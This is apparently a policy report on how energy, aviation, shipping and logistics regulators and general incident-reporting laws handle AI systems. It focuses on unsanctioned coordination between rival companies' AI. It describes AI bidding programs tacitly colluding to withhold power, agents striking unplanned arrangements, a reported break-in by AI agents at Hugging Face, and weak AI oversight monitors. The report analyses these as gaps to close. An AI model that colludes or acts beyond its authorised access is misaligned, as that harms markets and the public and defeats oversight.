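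Ofgem published its first AI guidance in May 2025 and a second edition in May 2026. It considers the existing framework appropriate for AI and prefers to judge results rather than set detailed rules, which would have to anticipate every eventuality in a fast-changing technology. In the guidance, Ofgem explains how existing legal duties apply to AI, without adding new ones, and warns that breaching them still counts when AI is the cause.

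Ofgem is fairly specific about trading. It says that using AI to fix bids or pass sensitive prices between competitors could break competition law, and that an IT manager can be personally responsible. Companies should keep an audit trail to show that they tested their system for anti-competitive behaviour. This is sensible, but Ofgem also acknowledges that AI systems "cannot be fully tested, nor completely explained". A company could test its program thoroughly on its own and still not learn how it would behave when trading against a rival's program.

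The industry wanted looser guidance. In its response to the first draft, the trade association Energy UK (2025) asked Ofgem to replace "should be" with "could be" in its descriptions of good practice, and objected to the expectation that every organisation appoint an AI officer. In the current edition, Ofgem only suggests that companies consider the benefits of having one. Ofgem has also set up a "Reg Lab" where companies can discuss unusual uses of AI, and has proposed a technical sandbox.

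In the United States, state commissions regulate local utilities while FERC oversees wholesale markets. On 24 March 2026, Arizona commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opened a formal inquiry into how utilities use AI, the first by a state commission according to EEPower's *Arizona’s AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove* (2026). The Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (2026) asks electricity, gas and larger water companies to describe their use of AI in areas such as forecasting, storm response and buying equipment. It also promises a workshop before the end of the year; Mondaq expected it in October.

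The inquiry has so far focused on gathering information. Mondaq reported that, as of August 2026, no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations, let alone binding rules. The topics Arizona listed concern each utility's internal use of AI, and the announcement does not mention bidding or how one company's system reacts to another's.

### One company at a time

Most of these rules apply to one company and its own system. NERC's standards protect that company's computers, REMIT requires controls on its trading program, and the AER's checklist helps it confirm that its bids are lawful. Companies A and B could each pass every check and still hold back 60 MW on the same evening.

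Regulators can reasonably answer that the duties they impose apply to companies but their surveillance covers the market. FERC's analysts and the AER can compare the bids of A and B, which neither company could safely do itself, so they can see much more than an auditor hired by one company could. But if the comparison reveals a pattern that two programs reached without an agreement, the regulator may have no rule to enforce.

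AI suppliers are harder for electricity regulators to reach because they do not need a generator's licence to sell software. An industry report cited by the AEMC's staff counted 15 providers of automated bidding technology in Australia in 2021. Respondents to Ofgem's consultation raised the same gap, and Ofgem's *AI in the energy sector guidance consultation* maintains that revisions to the guidance have fully addressed it. The guidance now includes technology companies and AI developers in its audience. It says that an infrastructure company cannot outsource responsibility for the AI it buys, but acknowledges that the company may have little influence on a system's design and depend heavily on what the developer discloses.

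Some laws do reach suppliers directly. In Australia, a software provider can be liable if it is "directly or indirectly concerned in" a customer's breach, and FERC's rule against manipulation applies to any entity, licensed or not. These provisions work well when a supplier helps a customer cheat, but poorly for correlated behaviour. If twenty batteries follow one faulty forecast and none of their owners has broken a rule, there is no breach for the supplier to be concerned in, even though it may be the only company that could have seen all twenty plans in advance.

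Specialisation inside a regulator can also obscure the cause of a shortage. Suppose that profit-seeking programs leave the grid with very little spare capacity on a hot evening, and then a power plant fails. Market staff would examine the high prices and find a plausible reason for each bid, while reliability staff would examine the failure and find that each plant followed its instructions. Neither group would necessarily ask whether the bidding programs had together produced the shortage. The AEMC's staff warn that self-learning programs might seek profit by pushing the power system to the edges of its safe operating range.

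The regulators can point out that one agency often does both jobs. FERC enforces both the reliability standards and the rule against manipulation. Ofgem has duties in wholesale market abuse, competition and the security of network and information systems, so it could investigate all three aspects of such an evening without asking another agency for its files. Australia divides the work among more bodies, which is one reason the AEMC's staff wanted a joint working group.

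Australia's electricity market also has a physical safeguard. AEMO's dispatch program combines bids with the grid's security limits before sending each plant its instructions, so a reckless set of bids should produce high prices before it causes a blackout. This safeguard covers only equipment that takes part in dispatch, and many household batteries do not. The reform that AEMO has proposed to pause was meant to bring more of them in.

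## The case for leaving it to sector regulators: aviation, shipping and road freight

Aviation regulators act earlier than electricity regulators, who mostly watch what bidding programs do and intervene afterwards. A manufacturer has to show that safety equipment works before an airline may fly with it. Where machines from different companies have to act together, a common standard specifies which messages they exchange and how they respond. This is the best example for people who want to leave AI to sector regulators. If two collision-avoidance units began to coordinate in a way that the standard does not describe, they would no longer match what was approved, and the authority could withdraw them from service without proving intent, an agreement or an artificial price.

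The common standard also lets engineers test both aircraft together in simulation, because both units follow the same published logic. An auditor of a single battery company's program cannot run such a joint test. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) describes such testing with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in which simulated encounters are used to find the limits of the logic.

### How two airliners choose opposite commands

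The unit on an airliner is called TCAS, for traffic alert and collision avoidance system. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, requires large airliners to carry it or an equivalent. TCAS follows fixed rules that engineers wrote, so it is not AI, but it is the most mature case of competitors' machines acting jointly when lives depend on it. An encounter runs like this:

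1. About once a second, each unit sends out a radio query. Aircraft nearby reply with their altitude and a unique address, and the delay in the reply gives their distance.
2. The unit estimates how soon the two aircraft will be closest. If that moment is near, it announces "traffic, traffic" so that the crew can look out.
3. If the danger remains, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point, the unit compares a climb with a descent. It assumes that the pilot will take about five seconds to react, and it picks the direction that leaves enough height between the aircraft.
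4. It sends its choice to the other aircraft as a restriction. A unit that is about to order a climb tells the other, in effect, not to pass above. The other unit then has to order a descent.
5. If both choose at the same moment and pick the same direction, the unit with the higher address reverses its choice.
6. Both units keep checking every second. They can strengthen a command or reverse it until the aircraft have passed.

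The tie-break in step 5 works because it is arbitrary. The units do not negotiate or weigh whose flight matters more. They can also send each other only a few different messages, which leaves them almost no room to make a private arrangement.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 passenger jet approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was handling both, because the company that ran the control centre had for years tolerated one controller working alone at quiet times while a colleague rested.

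The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later the two units issued opposite commands, as designed, telling the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing crew obeyed. A transcript in an appendix by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, records one Tupolev pilot pointing out that the unit "says 'climb'" and another answering that the controller "is guiding us down". Learmount, who reconstructed the sequence from the flight recorders and control tapes, notes that the controller repeated his instruction seven seconds after the unit's command, which may have confirmed the crew in their decision. They also ignored the unit's later command to climb faster. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) records 71 deaths.

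The machines had coordinated correctly, but a person with authority over only one half of the pair then gave an order that undid the arrangement. The Tupolev crew was not plainly breaking a rule. The Aviation Safety Network's list of causes, drawn from the official findings, includes incomplete and partly contradictory international and national regulations on collision avoidance. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* adds that the pilots' guide to TCAS described the system as a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could reasonably take to mean that the controller came first.

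In November 2003 ICAO ruled that a TCAS command takes precedence over a controller's instruction. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, allows exceptions only for fundamentals such as avoiding the ground, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

Supporters of sector regulation can fairly say that the regulator found a gap and closed it within 17 months. But the gap was already evident in 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided after a similar contradiction. Japan's report on that incident, which asked ICAO for the same change, appeared eleven days after Überlingen. Even with unusually good habits of reporting and investigation, the aviation sector did not act on the warning in time.

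The technical repair took much longer. TCAS could reverse its commands when one crew disobeyed, but European specialists had found weaknesses in that logic, and in 2004 they prompted a proposal to change it. The Flight Safety Foundation says the change, included in version 7.1, deals with a "vertical chase", in which one aircraft manoeuvres against its command and both end up going the same way. ICAO's final deadline for fitting version 7.1 was 2017, thirteen years after the proposal.

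ACAS X, a newer family of units, is closer to AI. Engineers set penalties for collisions and needless alerts, and a computer uses them to work out the best command for a vast number of situations in advance. The results go into tables that stay fixed in flight. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* accepts ACAS X as an alternative to TCAS, provided the two remain fully interoperable. Regulators could accept logic that no engineer had written line by line because they could still test it exhaustively and the messages between aircraft stayed compatible.

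### Drones that reserve their airspace

Small drones do not carry TCAS, and human controllers could not guide thousands of parcel flights a day over one city. Regulators have turned to private service providers, whose computers compare flight plans before take-off.

A drone delivery company sends its provider a flight plan, and the provider converts it into blocks of airspace with start and end times. One block might cover the air above a street, between 60 and 90 metres up, from 10:00 to 10:10. The provider checks a shared directory to see which other providers hold plans nearby, then fetches those plans. If another drone has already reserved part of that air at 10:05, the new flight has to leave later or take another route. Many providers use a standard from the industry standards body ASTM, under which the directory accepts a plan only when the provider shows that it has seen the latest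 version of every other plan in the area. Two companies therefore cannot claim the same block at the same moment. Engineers call this procedure strategic deconfliction.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021) already sets binding rules for drone companies, their service providers and the suppliers of common information in zones known as U-space. Each member state decides where to create these zones, and drones may fly in them only with the support of U-space services. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *What is a U-space airspace?* lists the four services every provider must be able to offer: identifying drones over a network, warning of restricted areas, reporting traffic and authorising flights. Providers need a certificate, which is valid throughout the EU.

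Certification is slow. In May 2025, ANRA Technologies became the first U-space service provider with an EASA certificate. Drones Magazin's *EASA certifies ANRA Technologies as first U-space service provider* says the evaluation took almost two years and covered safety, cybersecurity and business continuity as well as the services themselves.

The United States has proposed rules but still relies on a system of exceptions. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their pilots' sight, and Part 146, for the companies that supply them with traffic data. Unmanned Airspace's *Parts 108 and 146* explains that drone operators would have to connect to such a supplier. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* says the supplier would need an FAA certificate and a separate authorisation for each service, including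 strategic deconfliction. The proposal drew more than 3,000 comments. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the final version had been under White House review since 10 July and was due on 7 December. It also reported that Congress's audit office had found gaps in the FAA's planning.

Until the rule takes effect, the FAA approves long-range drone flights case by case. In 2024 it allowed two delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, to share airspace near Dallas by exchanging flight plans. RTTNews' *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026) describes a November waiver for a drone to fly from Louisiana to a Shell oil platform.

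Both schemes are good at keeping drones apart but weaker against companies that misuse them. In U-space, ordinary flights of equal priority get airspace in the order they request it. Suppose the booking programs of two delivery companies learned to reserve the best blocks every morning and cancel most of them at noon, so that a third company could never fly at peak times. Each flight plan would be valid and free of conflict, and the certified service would have worked as its approval requires, so a safety regulator might see nothing wrong.

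### What EASA and the FAA ask of AI

Aviation approval traditionally depends on tracing each function of a program to a written requirement. The functions of a machine-learning system can't be traced this way, because its behaviour comes from its training data. EASA (2026) acknowledges in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that such behaviour may be difficult to describe fully through requirements.

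EASA sorts AI into four levels according to how much a person still does. A tool for keeping aircraft apart could sit at any of them:

- At Level 0 it analyses radar data in the background, with no link to a decision.
- At Level 1 it suggests a new heading, and the controller decides.
- At Level 2 it issues the heading itself while the controller supervises and can override it.
- At Level 3 it separates aircraft with little or no human involvement in real time.

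EASA asks for more evidence as the system's level rises and the consequences of a failure get worse. It calls the additional work *learning assurance*. The developer has to show that the training data represent the conditions the system will meet and that the system copes with cases it has not seen. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog that summarises EASA's latest draft guidance, the agency makes up for missing requirements by having the developer state the conditions in which the system may work, such as a range of altitudes or types of traffic, and prove that it behaves acceptably within them.

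Most of this is still in draft. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, covering Levels 1 and 2. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its replies. A second proposal is meant to apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA's separate draft guidance, released in June, adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, as the battery programs in the earlier example did. For now, EASA applies its guidance to individual projects through special conditions.

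The FAA's 2024 AI safety roadmap distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed once in service, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing. A manufacturer can establish a learned system's safety during design and testing. This is harder for a learning system because it "may adapt in a manner that degrades performance", as the FAA puts it in a passage quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. The roadmap holds the designer and developer responsible, rather than the AI. The American method is no more settled than the European one. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a research report in the US transport department's library, reports that machine learning has great potential in collision avoidance but that it is unclear how to certify it.

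Neither EASA nor the FAA says much about several AI systems reacting to one another. EASA's paper suggests questions for an authority to ask an applicant, on topics such as the system's purpose, data, human role and monitoring. None is about how the system will respond to another company's AI. The closest is about how the applicant will detect unexpected behaviour after deployment, and that monitoring could catch an interaction once it had begun. The FAA's principles also focus on making each system safe.

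EASA's draft does include one case of a machine monitoring another. At Level 3, mefby explains, an independent "operational oversight system" could replace a human supervisor. Independence would need a strict definition. If the oversight system had been trained on the same data as the system it oversees, both could misread the same situation, and their apparent agreement would be correlated behaviour.

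A further difficulty is that the FAA runs American air traffic control as well as regulating aviation safety. A manufacturer has to convince an outside authority, so when the FAA adopts AI itself, another body has to question it. *Bedford* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the FAA used its AI platform SMART to monitor a SpaceX test flight and is considering AI for certification work. In October Democratic lawmakers asked Congress's audit office to review how the FAA had assessed the risks of a new AI-driven air traffic tool (Johnsson, 2026, *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*).

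### The code for autonomous ships

Shipping has taken a first step towards approving autonomy in advance. On 21 May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for ships that sail with little or no human crew. IMO (2026) says these ships must meet safety and environmental standards equivalent to those for conventional ships. The code is "goal-based", so it sets the required result and the owner must show that the ship's design achieves it.

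The code has applied to large cargo ships on international routes since 1 July 2026, but compliance is voluntary. According to the announcement reprinted in Sea and Job's *IMO adopts first global code for autonomous ships*, the voluntary phase will last at least two years while governments test the code and prepare to make it mandatory under the main treaty on safety at sea. In 2025, the IMO planned for a mandatory version to take effect in 2032.

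Crew on board or ashore must be able to understand the system's output, check decisions it initiates and override it, according to Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships*. These duties concern one ship and the people responsible for it.

The existing collision regulations still apply when ships meet. Like TCAS, they give each party a compatible role, but ships can work out their roles from their relative positions, without exchanging messages. When two motor vessels cross, the one that has the other on its starboard (right) side gives way, and the other holds its course. The vessel giving way must also turn early and clearly enough for the other to notice. This suits autonomous ships fairly well, but where the rules give no specific instruction, they rely on "the ordinary practice of seamen", and a program has no such practice to draw on. That would be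 a much bigger problem in a crowded strait with six ships, three of them autonomous, than in a meeting of two.

### Trucks, ports and warehouses

How much advance approval driverless trucks need depends on the country. American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves a driving system before it goes on sale. States fill some of the gap. Texas, where Aurora began its driverless service, passed a law in 2025 that requires companies to get state authorisation before running commercial vehicles without a driver. The company itself vouches for much of what the state requires, including that the truck can obey traffic law and stop itself safely if the system fails.

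Older rules still assume that a truck has a driver. Federal law requires the driver to set out warning devices around a stopped truck, which a driverless truck cannot do. Aurora asked to use flashing lights on the cab instead. The federal trucking regulator refused at first, then granted a temporary waiver in October 2025.

The EU's approach is closer to aviation's. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to seek approval for fully automated vehicles, including those that carry goods between fixed hubs on a set route. In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will require self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but the government does not plan to bring the full system into force until 2027.

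These laws regulate how one vehicle handles the traffic around it, but not how trucks from rival companies should act together. The main exception is platooning, in which trucks drive close behind one another with linked brakes. Texas has permitted it since 2017, so a linked pair there counts as sanctioned coordination. If trucks from two companies started to slow down together with no link and no permission, the law would hardly apply unless they drove dangerously.

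The software that decides where the trucks go has even less supervision. Ports use AI to predict when ships will arrive, assign berths, stack containers and give truck companies appointments. In warehouses, one controller typically routes the robots and reserves stretches of floor so that they do not collide, much as drone providers reserve airspace. This is safe largely because one company controls the whole system. Product-safety law covers the machines, but an authority that inspects a robot's brakes does not examine how its owner's scheduling software reacts to a supplier's software.

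Truck companies that use the same planning program can overload a port even if they have never exchanged a message. Suppose 50 companies use one such program, and a container terminal can serve 60 trucks an hour. The program predicts that the gate will be quiet at ten o'clock, so each company sends four trucks. The terminal needs three hours and 20 minutes to clear all 200. Drivers run out of legal working hours, containers miss their trains, and the queue blocks a public road.

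A road safety agency could inspect the trucks and find them roadworthy. The port authority could change its appointment system but would have no right to examine the planning program. The IMO deals with ship safety and pollution from ships, not with queues on land. A competition authority would look for an agreement and find none.

The United States has a regulator for the commercial side of ocean shipping, the Federal Maritime Commission. Shipping lines and terminals must file many of their agreements with it, and it can ask a court to block one that unreasonably reduces competition. The Commission can therefore see much of the sanctioned coordination in the industry. But when two pricing programs learn to follow each other's prices, there is no agreement to file. Aviation has the same gap, because its authorities certify airliners' collision-avoidance units but not the programs that set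 fares.

Late deliveries are usually less dangerous than collisions, so some in the industry would argue that logistics needs no such regulator. The case for oversight rests on the few goods that cannot wait, such as medicines or fuel for power plants, and on hubs that handle so much traffic that shippers have no good alternative.

### Would the method work for AI agents?

Aviation's method depends on writing down what a machine may do. An engineer can list every message that TCAS sends and simulate millions of encounters. An AI agent that books freight can write any sentence, use other software and try a plan that nobody anticipated, and two such agents can invent an arrangement in one conversation. Testing every pair of agents would be infeasible even if the agents stayed the same. Suppliers replace the underlying models every few months, while ANRA's certificate took almost two years.

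EASA's practice of approving a system for stated conditions offers a partial way round this. A port could restrict an agent to moving a truck's appointment by no more than two hours, through a form with four fixed fields. An authority could test that restriction. Two agents confined to the form would find it hard to strike a bargain in words, though they could still adjust to each other's appointments, as the two batteries did with their bids. The port would also lose some of the flexibility it wanted from an agent.

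EASA and the IMO both rely on human override, but it needs more thought than it usually gets. At Überlingen, a person overrode one of two coordinated systems and made the outcome worse. If a dispatcher stops one company's agent during a joint manoeuvre, the other company's agent has to be notified, and both companies must have agreed in advance which instruction takes precedence.

Defenders of the aviation approach reply that a system nobody can specify should not do the job. EASA's draft takes roughly this position on artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system able to do almost any task, which it says "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified", according to mefby. Large language models can be used for less critical tasks, under strict limits. This is a reasonable answer for a cockpit, because no aircraft can use the system until the authority approves it,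 and pilots can keep flying without it. A truck company needs no such permission to let an AI agent plan its deliveries, so in most of logistics, companies would be using agents while the regulator waited for a satisfactory way to approve them.

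## The case for mandatory incident reporting under general law

A law covering every sector could require companies to report harm that AI systems cause, even if there is no way to approve AI operators in advance. Supporters argue that harm arising between companies becomes visible only if all of them report to one place and use the same definition of an incident.

Suppose a supplier sells the same demand-forecasting program to a battery company, a cold-storage warehouse and a container terminal, and one night sends all three a faulty update. By morning the battery is empty, the warehouse has started every compressor at once and the terminal has booked too few cranes. Each company notices a small fault and corrects it. If the companies report the faults at all, three different regulators might each hear of one minor problem. An office that received all three reports would see that they involved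 the same program at the same hour, and could warn the supplier's other customers.

The United States has no such office. In a 2024 workshop report, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found well-established channels for sharing information about cyberattacks on infrastructure but no equivalent for AI. It called for clarity about what counts as an AI incident and which incidents companies should report, and suggested a central body to analyse incidents across sectors.

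### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, comes closest to a general law of this kind. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains that these are either safety components of products that EU law already regulates or systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III. Annex III's infrastructure entry covers AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

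Much therefore depends on the term "safety component", which the EU redefined in July 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them. According to the preamble, a system meant solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation has no safety purpose.

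A program that detects overloaded power lines and disconnects them would probably qualify. A battery's bidding program exists to earn money, so it would qualify only if its failure endangered somebody. Its supplier could argue that a bad bid only costs money, because the grid manager can call on other plants. A regulator could reply that a large fleet of batteries going offline might contribute to a blackout. But a bidding program that holds back power to raise the price would not qualify under this test, because it has not failed.

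The company that supplies a high-risk system, called the provider in the Act, must manage the system's risks throughout its life, document how it works, and design it so that people can oversee it. The infrastructure company that uses the system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff to supervise it, and monitor how it performs.

The Act is less general than it looks, because it mostly leaves the requirements for safety components in aircraft, trains and motor vehicles to each sector's own law. Only a handful of its articles apply to these components directly, and the duty to report serious incidents is not in any of them.

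The EU postponed the start of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under a grace period, a supplier that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the starting date may keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A bidding program that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. If the program retrains itself every night, lawyers will have to decide when retraining counts as a significant design change.

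### Article 73

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets out the central reporting duty. The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale. A serious incident is one in which an AI system's malfunction, or an incident involving it, leads directly or indirectly to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to somebody's health;
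- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its AI system and the incident. The report is due at the latest 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, or ten days if somebody has died and two if critical infrastructure is disrupted. According to *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a guide for software developers, the provider may send an incomplete report first and must then investigate without destroying evidence. An infrastructure company that discovers a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authority. Latham & Watkins (2025) put the maximum fine for failing to report at 15 million euros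 or 3 percent of turnover.

The reporting duty in Article 73 currently applies to almost nothing. It formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but the amended *Article 113* postpones the rules that make a system high-risk. Until December 2027, a supplier of infrastructure software can reasonably say that it has no high-risk system to report on.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists their deadlines, the shortest of which is two days, for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the law required a report in that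 case but may not in future ones.

### Guidelines for one system at a time

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation, which ran until 7 November 2025, on how to apply Article 73. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) notes that the draft covers only high-risk systems, not the duty on general-purpose models. The Commission intended to have a final version ready for August 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary of that summer's developments, lists final guidelines on general-purpose models and on transparency, and a draft on classifying high-risk systems, but no final guidance on serious incidents.

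In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticise the draft guidelines for assuming that each incident is caused by a single system and happens once. This criticism bears directly on unsanctioned coordination. Two of them work at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which studies interactions between AI systems. They cite the 2010 "Flash Crash", when automated trading systems reacted to one another and share prices collapsed within minutes. They want the guidelines to recognise that unexpected behaviour can arise from interaction between AI systems, and to cover harm that accumulates over many small events.

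The Commission could accept much of this without changing the law, because the Act already covers harm that an AI system causes indirectly. But guidelines only interpret the Act. They are not legally binding, although the critics say they are, and they cannot make a bidding program high-risk.

Better guidelines would not solve the problem of causation either. In the earlier example, neither battery could raise the price if it held back alone. If each battery's supplier tests its program against a rival that bids normally, it will find no harm. Both suppliers could honestly conclude that their own system did not cause the incident, and neither would report it.

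The critics also complained that the draft gave outsiders and whistleblowers no clear way to report problems. The AI Office has since opened several routes, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Anyone can file a named complaint, and people who work with a provider can report anonymously, but both routes cover only AI systems within the AI Office's remit. That includes systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's own developer, with exceptions for some sectors that have their own supervisor. If battery A runs an AI agent from a large AI developer and battery B runs a specialist's bidding program, engineers at the two suppliers may have to report concerns to different authorities.

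### The main reporting duties compared

Other general laws already require incident reports, or soon will. The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires them through member states' own laws. In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), also from 2022, will require companies to report once a detailed rule from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, takes effect. California and New York have passed frontier model laws with reporting requirements.

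| Law and status in late 2026 | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 73.** High-risk rules for infrastructure start on 2 December 2027 | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2, 10 or 15 days | National market surveillance authority |
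| **EU AI Act, Article 55.** In force | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident involving the model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office |
| **NIS2.** In force through national laws, some of them late | Most medium-sized and large companies in listed sectors, including energy and transport | Cyber incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the company, or considerable damage to others | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report within a month | National cyber response team or authority |
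| **CIRCIA.** Final rule under White House review in mid-November | Companies in 16 infrastructure sectors, with exceptions for smaller ones | Substantial cyber incident; ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom | CISA |
| **California, SB 53.** In force since 1 January 2026 | Developer of a frontier model | Injury or death after theft of a model or loss of control over it; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police |
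| **New York, RAISE Act.** Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large developer of frontier models | Critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | New office in the state Department of Financial Services |

The rule implementing CIRCIA has been delayed repeatedly. CISA proposed it in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, where it was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects it to take effect in early 2027.

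### One hour without 120 megawatts

Suppose the AI operators of companies A and B each hold back 60 MW for an hour, as in the earlier example. The gas plant fills the gap at a higher price, and nobody loses power.

If the batteries are in the EU, Article 73 does not apply, because the bidding programs are probably not high-risk and no disruption has occurred. NIS2 covers companies that provide energy storage, but it defines an incident as an event that compromises data or the services provided through computer systems. A and B would both say that their systems worked all evening, and each profited from the hour.

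In the United States, CIRCIA would not require a report even once its rule is in force. A reportable incident must jeopardise information or an information system "without lawful authority", according to the text quoted in National Law Review. That covers a hacker who switches off a battery, and perhaps an AI agent that breaks into a rival's computers, but not two programs that submit bids their owners authorised. The state laws do not apply either, because no frontier developer is involved and nobody is hurt. Nobody in either jurisdiction has to report what happened in that hour to anyone listed in the table.

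Now suppose the gas plant fails to start, and the grid manager has to disconnect several thousand homes for an hour. The local network company might send a NIS2 warning within 24 hours, and so might A and B if they decide that their programs malfunctioned. In the warning, a company has to state whether it suspects a malicious or unlawful act and whether other countries could be affected. In the final report, it has to give the likely root cause. It doesn't have to state in either document whether another company's system did the same thing at the same moment. If the batteries are in different countries, the reports may go to different national teams.

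Article 73 would have little effect even after December 2027, and even if both programs counted as high-risk. An hour-long blackout is serious but not obviously irreversible. If a patient died because a home ventilator lost power, the ten-day reporting deadline could apply, but each supplier would have to consider separately whether its own program had caused the death.

The law does not ensure in either version that anyone learns the action was joint. An energy regulator could notice this from the bids, but it would not need any of these reports to do so.

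Supporters of mandatory reporting could answer that the law only needs different triggers, based on physical effects. It could require a report whenever an AI operator withdraws more than 50 MW during a shortage, whatever the reason, with the time, the software version and the data that prompted the change. A and B would then both have to file, and an analyst would see that they had withdrawn power in the same minute. The reports wouldn't establish whether the programs had responded to each other or merely shared a forecast. The threshold would also have to be high enough to exclude the thousands of harmless changes that bidding programs make every day.

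### Aviation's confidential reports

Aviation offers the best evidence that shared reports can save lives. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning on to TWA.

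The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. A pilot or controller who makes a mistake can report it to NASA rather than to the FAA, which could punish them. NASA removes the names, looks for patterns and issues alerts. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes. Pilots and controllers have filed more than two million reports. The EU has gone further by making it compulsory to report certain incidents, while protecting people who report honest mistakes.

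Confidential reporting works in aviation partly because every incident has witnesses. When two aircraft come too close, both crews and a controller may be able to describe what happened. When a battery's software places bids overnight, there may be no witness. Pilots also share the danger they report, whereas a company whose program has found a profitable pattern has little reason to investigate it. Confidential reporting would therefore suit faults and near misses better than tacit collusion. It would still allow an engineer who noticed odd messages between two companies' agents to report them without risking her job.

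Collecting reports does not ensure that anyone acts on them. After the 2025 collision near Washington, which killed 67 people, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed records from before the accident and found that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other near the same airport more than 15,000 times in just over three years. The FAA had not recognised the danger.

### Independent accident investigation

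The NTSB is the second part of aviation's method. It investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines or impose fines, so it can criticise the FAA as freely as it criticises a pilot. Under international standards, the purpose of a safety investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame.

Such investigators can obtain evidence from everyone involved. At Überlingen, they used recordings from both aircraft and the control centre to compare the controller's instruction with the commands of both units. An investigator with the same powers over A and B could take both programs, replay the evening and change one program's bids to see whether the other responded. Neither company could do this alone, and none of the laws in the table provides for it.

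### Under-reporting, overload and duplication in cybersecurity

The record in cybersecurity is much less encouraging. When the FBI infiltrated the Hive ransomware gang in 2022, it found that only about 20 percent of the gang's victims had reported the attack to law enforcement. Companies fear lawsuits, bad publicity and regulators, and many do not expect much help in return. The victims could hardly have missed these attacks. Companies would probably report an even smaller share of AI interactions that they may not notice.

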